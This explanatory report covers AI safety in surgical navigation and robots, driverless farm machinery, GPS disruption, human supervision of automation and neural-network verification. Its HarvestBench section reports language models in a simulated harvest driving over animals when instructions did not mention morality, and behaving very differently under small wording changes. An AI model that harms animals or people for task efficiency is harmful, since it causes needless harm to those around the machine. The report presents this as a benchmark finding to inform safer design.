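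In the roughly three years before that, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Reuters found at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events from the period afterwards. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly when the system allegedly showed surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Cerebrospinal fluid leaked from one patient's nose, a surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

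Both stroke patients sued in Texas. The same surgeon performed their operations, in June 2022 and May 2023. One patient argues that TruDi was safer before AI was added, and alleges that Acclarent wanted AI as a marketing tool and set a goal of only 80 percent accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify these claims. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed the system but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused injury.

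The FDA received roughly nine times as many reports a year as before, which is a reason to investigate but can't settle the question. If surgeons had also used the system nine times as often, the rate of reports per operation would be unchanged. The FDA warns that reports often lack detail, that it sometimes receives several about one incident, and that reports alone cannot establish blame. A report may record only that the system was in use when something went wrong.

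The system can also show the wrong position without any fault in the AI. RegDataLab's *Z-2507-2024* (2024) records that Integra recalled 265 TruDi suction instruments in July 2024 because incorrect calibration could make the tip appear in the wrong place. RegDataLab's *Z-0420-2026* (2025) covers 1,198 adapters that might not meet the specified accuracy when surgeons used them with certain versions of another part. Neither recall shows that these parts caused the reported injuries, but both involve the kind of error the reports describe, so an investigator would have to rule out calibration, tracking and setup before blaming the machine learning.

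The lawsuits may produce better evidence, such as the company's own tests from before and after the change. On 21 September 2026, a Texas appeals court rejected Acclarent's petition over the disclosure of redacted parts of documents, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟*. The court did not rule on whether the system had injured anyone.

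Reports about other AI devices are just as hard to interpret. Reuters counted 1,401 between 2021 and October 2025 that concerned devices on the FDA's AI list, but only 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Reports said that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses in 16 cases. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one. If Medtronic is right, the reports overstated the number of missed events 16-fold, but its review was not independent.

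### Surgery without a surgeon's hands

TruDi gives the surgeon information, and the surgeon moves the instruments. Most surgical robots also move only as a surgeon directs. Some cut by themselves, for example by milling bone along a path a surgeon has approved, but bone is rigid and stays where the scan showed it. Soft tissue stretches, slips and bleeds, so a robot operating on it has to keep adjusting its plan.

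In 2022, researchers at Johns Hopkins University tested their Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot on live pigs. It stitched together two ends of the small intestine in four animals through small openings in the abdomen. An operator chose between plans that the software proposed, and the robot then placed the stitches. Its stitching was more consistent than that of expert surgeons. Spacing the stitches evenly matters because a gap can let the contents of the intestine leak into the abdomen.

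A second Johns Hopkins system, SRT-H, relies much more on machine learning. It learned from recordings of surgeons operating on tissue from dead pigs. One model uses camera images to produce the next instruction in words, such as to place a clip, and another turns that instruction into movements. In results published in 2025, the system clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight pig gallbladders, a sequence of 17 steps, without a person correcting it. It took longer than a surgeon. It also worked when the researchers varied the robot's starting position and added dye that looked like blood.

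With only eight successes, the robot's true failure rate could be as high as 31 percent at 95 percent confidence, even if the eight gallbladders were typical of those it would operate on in practice. Human surgeons seriously injure the bile duct in only a few of every 1,000 gallbladder removals. To show that its rate of such injuries is below 3 in 1,000, the robot would need about 1,000 operations without one.

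The tissue was also easier to work with than a patient's, because organs from dead pigs don't bleed or move with breathing, and these had none of the inflammation and scarring that make some gallbladders dangerous to remove. Like a humanoid robot, an autonomous surgical robot can't always make itself safe by stopping. If it stops with an artery partly cut, the patient keeps bleeding, so a surgeon has to be ready to take over within seconds. The FDA published draft guidance on robotically assisted surgery in September 2026 and has made finalising it a priority for the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

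## What does farm machinery need that AI lacks?

A tractor, unlike a surgical robot, is usually safe once it stops. Detecting when it should stop is difficult, because people and animals can be anywhere in a field and the crop may hide them. Tractors are dangerous even with a driver. *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues, 2017) cites a 1998 survey which found that tractors were the leading cause of death in farming and that run-overs caused nearly a quarter of tractor deaths.

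Farm software can cause harm through bad advice as well as through collisions. Programs advise farmers on spraying, irrigation and feeding, and many farms may use the same program. One bad recommendation might therefore damage crops or livestock on thousands of farms in one season, even if it injures nobody.

### Why fields are hard for sensors

A factory robot can slow down whenever a laser scanner detects a solid object. The same rule would constantly stop a tractor in an orchard, where it often has to push through branches and tall weeds. Pezzementi and colleagues point out that laser scanning alone cannot distinguish people from some plants that the machine should drive over. The system therefore has to recognise people, which usually means using a trained model.

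Farm workers also look different from the pedestrians in most training images. They crouch, bend over and climb ladders, and someone who falls may lie there with nobody else around. Branches hide people from the side and undergrowth hides their legs. Wind keeps the background moving, and the seasons change its colour and density, so a model trained in spring may face distribution shift by autumn. Dust and fog can obscure people further. *Food's future* notes that animals may panic near a robot and hurt themselves or workers. Many fields have a weak mobile signal, so a machine can't rely on a distant person or computer to spot a hazard in time.

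Slopes lengthen the stopping distance. With all wheels braking, a vehicle going downhill slows at roughly

*a* = *g* × (*μ* × cos *θ* − sin *θ*)

where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared, *μ* is the grip of the tyres and *θ* is the angle of the slope. A mower travelling at 4.2 metres per second with a grip of 0.4 needs about 2.3 metres to stop on level ground and 7 metres on a 15-degree slope, before counting the time its sensors take to react. A slope can also tilt the sensors away from the ground ahead.

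Young roe deer lie still in tall crops even as a mower approaches, which makes them almost impossible to see from the machine. *Use of aerial thermography to reduce mortality of roe deer fawns* describes how people found fawns with thermal cameras on drones and moved them to safety. Mowing began immediately afterwards so the fawns would not have time to return. A similar search could help a driverless mower, but it would not protect a person who walked into the field later.

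### How often do detectors miss people?

*Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) gives results for two networks designed to detect people in laser scans. One used only the distance to each point, and the other also used the strength of the reflected light.

| Network's input | People found | People missed | Miss rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 642 | 77 | 11% | 101 |
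| Distance and reflection | 598 | 126 | 17% | 11 |

The second network raised far fewer false alarms but missed more people. Common false alarms included tree trunks and rubbish bins. Each network found some people that the other missed, so using both could help, but neither can find someone the laser beam doesn't reach.

These miss rates apply to single scans, and an approaching machine takes many. If every scan had an independent 11 percent chance of missing a person, five misses in a row would happen less than once in 60,000 approaches. But a branch that hides someone in one scan will probably still hide them in the next, so repeated misses could be much more common than that. Both networks used Mask R-CNN, a design from 2017, and newer models may do better.

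Training on farm images helps. Pezzementi and colleagues collected 76,000 labelled images of people in apple and orange orchards, plus 19,000 without people, and tested three leading detectors from research on city streets. The detectors' success in cities did not transfer directly to orchards. The researchers' own detector did substantially better, especially on people who appeared small in the image.

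Other collections are much smaller. *FieldSAFE* (2017) contains about two hours of recordings from a mower in Denmark, with mannequins in the grass and four people who walked, sat and lay in the field. *A Novel Dataset for Evaluating and Alleviating Domain Shift for Human Detection* (2022) has 805 labelled images from a field robot, but only 158 show people. Even if a detector found the people in all 158 and the images were independent, the rule of three would only put its miss rate below about 2 percent.

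Testing also has to cover the weather. In *Concept and Realization of a Novel Test Method* (2021), Meltebrink, Ströer and colleagues describe an outdoor test stand they built between a silo and a cultivated field in Germany. The stand runs day and night, with extra tests during rain or fog. It tests 15 sensor systems, including laser scanners, radar, cameras and ultrasound, by moving them and a child-sized dummy towards each other from different directions. The dummy wears black cotton that reflects under 2 percent of near-infrared light, because the clothing on dummies for car tests reflects 40 to 60 percent and would be too easy to detect.

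The researchers designed the test stand for a driverless feed mixer with a top speed of 2 metres per second. If the mixer is at top speed and a child runs towards it at 2.3 metres per second, the two close a gap of 5.75 metres, the longest the stand can test, in 1.3 seconds. A faster field tractor would need a larger test area, for the same reason that a faster robot arm needs a greater separation distance. Meltebrink, Komesker and colleagues (2022) report in *REDA* that the mixer's manufacturer could not find a suitable sensor on the market. They also warn that a sensor can meet functional-safety standards and still be unfit to detect people in outdoor conditions such as fog.

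### What ISO 18497 requires

ISO 18497 is the main safety standard for automated farm machines. Its 2024 edition covers partially automated, semi-autonomous and autonomous machinery in four parts: machine design, protection against obstacles, the zones where a machine may operate autonomously, and methods of verification. Broadly, manufacturers must define where a machine may work, protect people and obstacles in its path, and test that these protections work.

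The choice of test object is especially important for trained models, because they may learn to recognize only that object. A draft of the standard's first edition used a barrel-shaped obstacle. A bumper that stops for a barrel will also stop for a leg, but Steen, Christiansen and colleagues trained a network that detected the barrel well and ignored people in the same images (*Using Deep Learning to Challenge Safety Standard for Highly Autonomous Machines in Agriculture*, 2016).

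Manufacturers were still working on better tests after the new edition appeared. *Agricultural Industry Initiatives on Autonomy* (2025) describes a working group at VDMA, the German machinery makers' association, that was developing guidelines for testing whether sensors detect people. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) proposes a framework for describing a farm machine's operating domain. The car industry has had a standard for such descriptions since 2023. A sprayer's domain might include crop height, slope and dust as well as weather and speed.

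### California's operator rule

California has had a stricter requirement since 1977. Self-propelled farm equipment must "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls" when moving under its own power. The rule predates driverless tractors but has kept many of them out of the state's fields.

In August 2024, California's workplace-safety agency, Cal/OSHA, clarified that farmers may use driverless machines when no workers are present, because the field is then not a worksite under its jurisdiction. *CA to revisit ban on driverless tractors* (Hampton, 2025) describes how this helped the makers of GUSS, an orchard sprayer. One person in a pickup truck beside the field can monitor up to eight sprayers. Each moves at about 2 miles per hour, detects obstacles by laser, and has a bumper that cuts the engine and locks the brakes. It also pauses within 30 feet of a vest that supervisors wear,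 a distance it would take about ten seconds to cover. A visitor without a vest has to rely on the laser and the bumper.

Keeping people out of the field makes detecting them less critical, much as a fence does around a robot. That isn't possible for jobs such as carrying fruit for pickers, where the machine has to move among people. Cal/OSHA's Standards Board announced an advisory committee on the rule in November 2024. Labour advocates have raised concerns about safety and job losses. The California Farm Bureau, which published Hampton's article, wants the rule changed. The bureau's Bryan Little argues that regulators should compare driverless machines with current practice, not with an unachievable ideal. His case is reasonable for sprayers, since conventional ones expose their drivers to pesticide.

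The rule was still in force at the end of August 2026, and the board does not appear to have voted on a change. Coryell (2026), in *Safety standards could be preventing greater safety in Mendocino County’s vineyards?*, reports that organic vineyards could use autonomous machines with ultraviolet lamps to fight disease without spraying, but that state code requires human direction. The ultraviolet light can also injure people. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) analysed the risks of a similar strawberry robot and found that the riskiest situation was a person approaching unseen from the side while the robot moves between rows.

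### The May 2024 solar storm

Farm machines can also fail together when they depend on the same outside service. US farmers used automated guidance, which steers tractors in parallel rows using satellite positioning, on about 72 percent of planted acreage, according to the most recent figures in *Impact of the Gannon Storm on corn production across the Midwestern USA* (Griffin, Knipp and colleagues, 2025). These systems are mostly conventional software, with a driver in the seat, but driverless tractors often depend on the same signals.

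On 10 May 2024, during corn planting, the strongest geomagnetic storm in 20 years disturbed the upper atmosphere and distorted GPS signals. Farmers told researchers that tractors had veered 10 to 20 metres off course or lost their position altogether, according to NSF's *Space weather impacts on GPS extend to polar regions*. In 404 Media's *Solar storm knocks out tractor GPS systems during peak planting season*, a Nebraska farmer said all the tractors were idle at the ends of the fields.

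The cost is uncertain. Griffin and colleagues estimated that delayed planting reduced Midwestern corn production by between $69.6 million and $1.7 billion. Nobody had counted the affected acres, so they had to assume how many farms stopped and how much a delay reduces the harvest. At the time, AgWeb's *Solar Storms Knocked Connected Machines Offline* quoted a farm lender who knew of scattered delays but no major disruption. Even the high estimate, 424 million bushels, is less than five bushels for each acre of corn planted in the US that year.

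Returning to manual steering solved only part of the problem, because planters also use satellite positioning to shut off individual sections over ground that already has seed, and a driver cannot do that by hand. Griffin and colleagues therefore argue that losing the technology does not simply return a farm to its earlier level of efficiency.

A tractor that stops when it loses its signal costs money, but an undetected position error could be dangerous. If a driverless tractor's position reading is off by 20 metres, the tractor could drive onto a road while its map shows it inside the permitted zone. A second receiver wouldn't help if a solar storm distorted both signals in the same way, so the tractor would need an independent check, such as a camera that recognises the field's edge.

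### The same mistake on 10,000 farms

Advice software can create a similar dependency without any satellite. Suppose 10,000 farms each have a 1 percent chance per year of following a seriously wrong irrigation plan. If the mistakes are independent, about 100 farms follow a bad plan each year, and the number rarely exceeds 130. If all the farms use one model that makes the same mistake everywhere, all 10,000 fail together in one year out of 100 on average, and none fail in the other years. The average number of failures per year is the same, but neighbours, insurers and food supplies can absorb 100 failures at once far more easily than 10,000. Real farms fall between these two cases, because soils and weather differ and some farmers will reject bad advice.

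Tzachor, Devare and colleagues (2022) examined such system-wide risks in *Responsible artificial intelligence in agriculture requires systemic understanding of risks and externalities*. They were concerned that farm data may be unreliable or irrelevant to the places where people use the models. They also warned that models optimised for yield could damage ecosystems, and that an attack on a widely used platform, or a fault in it, could affect many farms. Their suggestions include involving ecologists in design, giving farmers more control of data through cooperatives, and testing new systems in digital environments first. The paper identifies ways harm could spread but does not measure how often this happens.

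A gradual rollout would limit the damage only if it allowed enough time for mistakes to show. Damage from too much weedkiller may be visible within days, but the effect of too little fertiliser might not be clear until harvest. A supplier that sent updates to every farm each month could spread a mistake long before anyone measured the lost yield.

### Will a language model pay to spare an animal?

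Detecting an obstacle is of little use if the software then decides to drive on. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested such decisions by having language models run two tractors in a simulated corn harvest. Conventional software did the steering. When an obstacle blocked the route, it paused and sent the model a text description of what was ahead. The model could drive over the obstacle, swerve using a stated amount of fuel, usually 2 units, or take a long detour. Running over an animal or hay bale carried no penalty, while hitting a rock used 10 units of fuel and dented the tractor. Each tractor had ample fuel to bring in the whole harvest without hitting anything.

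Nine models made 7,201 decisions. One set of instructions listed moral conduct, without defining it, among the things the crew would be scored on. A neutral set left morality out, and neither set mentioned animals. The table shows the percentage of encounters with animals in which the model drove on. The last column comes from later runs that omitted four bullet points on how the tractor works.

| Model | Moral instructions | Neutral instructions | Moral, without driving rules |
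|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4 | 100 | 0.9–1.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9 | 84.6 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4 | 100 | 1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5 | 98.4 | 0.9–1.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4 | 91.0 | 2.8–4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8 | Not comparable | 2.8–3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7 | 100 | 3.6–4.2 |
| Mistral Small | 88.8 | 92.2 | Not run |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.2–99.4 |

The models hit almost no rocks, so they evidently understood the controls and the stated costs. GPT-5.6 Terra killed only three animals in 712 encounters and still brought in the most corn from its own field, so sparing animals didn't require a poor harvest. About 22 percent of swerves were free, yet some models drove over animals even in those cases. All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals, perhaps because farm animals are worth money or because some of the wild species could count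 as pests.

The effect of wording is the most worrying result for anyone who wants a language model to control a machine. Adding the four bullet points of driving rules, which never mentioned animals, raised Gemini's rate roughly tenfold. Filler text of the same length had no such effect, so the content of the rules was responsible, though the researchers could not explain why. Real instructions for a tractor would consist largely of driving rules. Turning off Claude Haiku 4.5's step-by-step reasoning also raised its rate, from 4.5 to 94.3 percent.

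Explicit instructions worked much better. When Brazilek and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 that the treatment of animals would count towards the score, both drove over fewer than 1 percent of the animals. A designer who wants a machine to stop for animals should therefore say so, and preferably build the rule into conventional software that the language model cannot override. A real machine should also stop when the model gives an unusable reply. The game treated such replies, which made up 0.2 percent of the total, as decisions to drive on.

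The test doesn't show how often a real tractor would hit an animal. The models never had to find a pig in tall grass, because the software named it and listed the options. They may also have treated the choice as part of a game. No people appeared in the field. The results do show that a model can behave well on a task under one set of instructions and badly on the same task under another, so a safety test has to use the exact instructions the machine will have in service.

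### Few public accident records

Driverless farm machines appear to have no public record comparable to Waymo's crash and mileage data. US crash-reporting rules for automated vehicles apply to public roads, and the main national survey of workplace injuries leaves out farms with fewer than 11 employees. An accident on a family farm may therefore never enter the statistics, and any report of it may not show whether a trained model was in control.

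The rule of three gives too low a limit when injuries go unreported. If only a share *r* of injuries is reported, the 95 percent upper limit on the injury rate after *n* hours without a report is 3/(*r* × *n*). Suppose 1,000 driverless machines each work 500 hours in a season and nobody reports an injury. With complete reporting, the upper limit would be one injury in about 167,000 hours. If only one injury in five is reported, the limit rises to one in about 33,000 hours, so the machines could have injured up to 15 people that season.

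Hours in empty fields are also weak evidence of whether a machine detects people. If someone comes into its path once every 1,000 hours, those 500,000 hours include only 500 encounters. Even with complete reporting and no injuries, 500 encounters would show only that the machine injures someone in fewer than about one encounter in 167.

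## Can a human supervisor make up for the AI's failures?

A person monitoring eight driverless orchard sprayers from a pickup truck is supposed to notice any visitor a sprayer fails to detect. Many organisations that doubt an AI's reliability similarly leave the final decision to a person. NERC advises grid operators to keep the final say, hospitals leave diagnosis to doctors, and some laws require human oversight.

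A supervisor can correct an AI only if there is enough time to act, which Waymo's remote staff lacked during the San Francisco power cut. The supervisor also needs information that doesn't come only from the AI, must be paying attention when the AI fails, and must still have the skill to do the job without it. Supervisors also need real authority to overrule the AI. An employee who has to justify every unnecessary stop to a manager will probably stop the machine less often.

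### When the AI and the supervisor miss the same hazard

Suppose an AI misses 1 percent of hazards and a supervisor catches 90 percent of the ones it misses. Together they miss 0.1 percent:

share that both miss = share the AI misses × share of those that the person also misses = 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001

The 90 percent has to be the person's success rate on the hazards the AI misses, which may be much lower than their rate on hazards in general. Darkness, fog and obstructions make hazards harder for both cameras and people to see. The table shows an invented example with 100,000 hazards, a tenth of them in poor visibility.

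| | Good visibility | Poor visibility | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Hazards the AI misses | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |
| Share the person misses | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| Hazards both miss | 9 | 451 | 460 |

The AI still misses 1 percent of cases overall and the person still misses 10 percent, but both miss the same 0.46 percent, more than four times the first estimate of 0.1 percent. Separate tests of the AI and the person would not reveal this, so engineers would have to test the person on cases the AI had missed.

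The supervisor can also catch a smaller share of the AI's misses because the AI has improved. Suppose an update halves the AI's miss rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, but the supervisor relaxes and now catches only 75 percent of the misses. Together they miss 0.125 percent, which is more than before the update.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why supervision often becomes harder as automation improves. She wrote mainly about industrial process plants, and argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators. The remaining work is usually to watch the automatic system and take over when something goes wrong.

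Operators lose manual skill when they don't use it. After months of monitoring, someone who once ran the process smoothly may overcorrect, then be unable to tell whether odd readings come from a fault or from their own adjustments. But people usually have to take over when the process is already behaving strangely, so they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge also worried that the first automated plants depended on staff who had learned by running them manually, which later generations would not have done.

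Operators also need to know what the process is doing when they take over. In manually controlled plants, they might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. A supervisor who suddenly has to take over has no time to prepare this way.

Attention is another problem. Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can alert them to changes, but somebody has to notice if the alarm fails, and at FirstEnergy in 2003 nobody noticed. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

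Bainbridge was more concerned that nobody can check a computer's decisions as it makes them if a company uses it because it weighs more factors, faster, than a person can. The operator can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable. She was writing about computers that followed fully specified rules, which an engineer could at least examine afterwards, but a trained model is difficult to examine even then.

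### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds before the crash.

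| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification switches repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision but holds back the brakes for one second, without an alert |
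| 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds as the car prepares to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it could not work out where she was going. Uber had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. In an emergency, the company relied mainly on the operator.

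The operator did have enough time. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it before it reached the pedestrian. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and respond. But this operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she had been looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. If a supervisor who is watching the road catches 90 percent of the hazards the AI misses, and one who is looking down catches none, then looking down 34 percent of the time reduces the catch rate to 59 percent. In the earlier example, the share of hazards that both miss would rise from 0.1 to 0.41 percent.

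The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also called this a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it seldom fails. She had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. The investigators cited research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so a supervisor will probably catch a smaller share of the AI's failures as the AI becomes more reliable.

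Uber had also weakened the other protections. About five months before the crash, it reduced the crew from two operators to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. It had disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever the self-driving software was on, to avoid radar interference and conflicting brake commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with that braking active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

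### How quickly can people take over?

Nineteen minutes before the crash, the same operator had taken control three seconds after an alert that the self-driving software was disengaging. She had a warning that time, and one case is weak evidence of how long other drivers would need.

In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers needed between about 2 and 26 seconds to take back control at 70 mph in situations that were not urgent. At that speed, a car covers roughly 60 metres in 2 seconds and 800 metres in 26. In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues reviewed 129 studies and found that drivers took over sooner when the situation was more urgent, and later when they were using a handheld device. As with the robot's reaction time, a designer has to allow for slow responses as well as average ones. A driver who has taken the wheel may still not understand what is happening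 on the road.

Some failures happen too fast for a person to respond, such as a short circuit that a grid's protective relays must isolate or the fall of a humanoid robot. Bainbridge concluded that failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning require a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the process. People cannot supervise a relay while it acts, but they can set its limits in advance and study its record afterwards.

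### Wrong advice and the doctors who follow it

Extra time doesn't guarantee that people will catch an AI's mistakes. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 27 radiologists, who classified 50 mammograms by how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, presented as coming from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

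| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least experienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The radiologists could see every image themselves, but they still tended to favour the AI's recommendation over other evidence, which is called automation bias. Experience reduced this bias, but even the most experienced group got over half of the cases wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. If a supervisor caught only 46 percent of the AI's misses in the earlier example, 0.54 percent of hazards would get past both. However, the experiment was small, and wrong suggestions were probably more frequent in it than they would be with a good commercial product.

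In *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries*, Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023) reviewed research on human-AI interaction in fields such as healthcare, energy and aviation and found it limited and inconsistent. Most of the measurements were subjective, such as how much users trusted the AI, which doesn't show how many of the AI's errors a supervisor would catch.

### Do doctors get worse without the AI?

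Bainbridge's warning about lost skill has been partly tested in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and a standard measure of their work is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that in late 2021 began using AI to highlight possible growths. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared roughly three months before the AI was introduced with three months afterwards.

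| | Before AI | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Share with an adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. Rogelberg (2025) reports that the result surprised Romańczyk, who suspected that overreliance on AI was partly responsible.

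The mix of patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower after adjustment for age and sex, but adjustment cannot remove differences that the centres did not record, and they did not record a reason for more than a third of the examinations.

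The doctors' results when using AI are another reason for caution. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 points, yet these doctors found fewer adenomas with AI than before they started using it. Either their own performance had fallen enough to cancel out the benefit of AI, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. If AI did cause the decline, reduced concentration seems a likelier explanation than lost ability, and might be easier to reverse.

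A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), covers three years at a single centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. In an analysis of 4,712 matched patients, detection without AI did not decline over time, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI arrived maintained a higher rate. This study was also observational, so the question remains open. Budzyń and colleagues recommend randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work with and without AI in a random order.

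### Where people and AI do better together

A doctor and an AI can still outperform a doctor alone. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. The study compared 269 doctors at 42 randomly selected facilities that had AI with 547 doctors at 97 facilities that did not. AI significantly increased adenoma detection among doctors of all skill levels. Radiologists in the Swedish breast-screening trial also found more cancers with AI.

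In both settings, the doctors were examining the images themselves instead of waiting for an AI to fail. The Uber operator, by contrast, had nothing to do for long periods and then a few seconds to prevent a death. Automatic emergency braking avoids that problem by having the person drive while the machine monitors for mistakes, which suits a machine better because it doesn't get bored.

When a person has to watch the machine, employers can make the job easier. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its cars, so the one in the driver's seat only had to watch the road and take over when needed. If that operator looked away for several seconds, a new camera system alerted them and notified a supervisor. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. The NTSB said these changes began to address the problem, but it had no crash data to show how much they helped.

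Giving supervisors more to do can keep them alert, but the extra work has to be part of the same task. PIARC's *Automation and Human Factors*, a guide for road engineers, recommends that users always have something to think about without having to multitask. Uber's lone operator had to record unusual events on a tablet, which meant looking away from the road.

Bainbridge suggested that operators could preserve their skills by controlling the process by hand for a short period in every shift or, if that is impractical, by practising rare emergencies on a simulator. She also argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. If people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods they can follow and work at a speed they can match, even if that makes it less efficient.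 These remedies cost money, and she expected operators of the most reliable systems to need the most training, since they get the least practice.

Supervision is most promising for slower work that gives staff hours to check the AI's answer, such as reviewing the next day's maintenance requests on a power grid. *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) sets out a European research programme on AI that would work with the staff who run power grids, railways and air traffic control. It proposes explaining the AI's recommendations to operators and designing systems in which people and AI learn from each other.

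Employers can also measure how often a supervisor catches the AI's errors. A hospital could mix old scans that its AI had misread into a radiologist's normal work, without saying which they were. If the radiologist corrected the AI on 30 out of 30 such scans, the hospital could be 95 percent confident, by the rule of three, that the radiologist catches at least about 90 percent of errors of that kind. The planted errors would have to be rare. Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a computer that appears to fail too often. A radiologist who expects frequent mistakes will also be more alert than one in ordinary practice.

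## Which engineering methods give guarantees, and how far do they reach?

A hospital that tests its radiologists on old scans can only estimate how many of an AI's errors they catch. Some engineering methods give a guarantee instead, either by proving that a system stays within a stated limit or by blocking any action that would break it. Each guarantee depends on assumptions, such as the accuracy of a sensor, and means little if they are wrong.

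### A proof for two neurons

Formal verification proves mathematically that a model or program satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. For a neural network, a verification tool calculates limits on each layer's output for the whole set at once, rather than trying inputs one at a time as tests do.

Suppose a tiny neural network sets the speed of a warehouse cart, in metres per second, from its distance *x* in metres to the nearest obstacle. Each neuron computes a simple sum and outputs zero if the sum is negative:

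*h*₁ = max(0, *x* − 1)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x* − 2)

speed = *h*₁ − *h*₂

Engineers want to prove that the speed never exceeds 1.5 metres per second at distances from 1 to 3 metres. Over that range, *h*₁ lies between 0 and 2, and *h*₂ between 0 and 1. Combining the highest *h*₁ with the lowest *h*₂ gives an upper bound of 2 metres per second, which is too high to prove the property. But the network's output can never reach 2, because *h*₁ is highest at 3 metres, where *h*₂ is 1.

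One remedy is to split the range into half-metre pieces. Between 2.5 and 3 metres, *h*₁ is at most 2 and *h*₂ at least 0.5, so the speed is at most 1.5. The other three pieces give limits of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, which completes the proof.

A second remedy is to track how each neuron depends on *x*. Throughout the range, *h*₁ equals *x* − 1, and *h*₂ is never less than *x* − 2. The speed is therefore at most (*x* − 1) − (*x* − 2) = 1, and no splitting is needed. If the engineers had asked for a maximum of 0.9, a search would have found a counterexample at 2 metres, where the speed is 1.

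The best current tools combine the two remedies by passing straight-line limits like *x* − 2 through every layer and splitting the problem where the limits are too loose. Splitting can require an enormous amount of computation. Each neuron that may be either zero or positive doubles the number of combinations, so 300 such neurons give more than 10⁹⁰.

### From aircraft advice to image recognition

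In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of 45 experimental neural networks built as a compact replacement for the large table of advice in ACAS Xu, the drone version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 neurons, took five inputs describing the two aircraft, and scored five possible advisories. One property was that a network would never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was directly ahead and approaching, within a specified range of distances.

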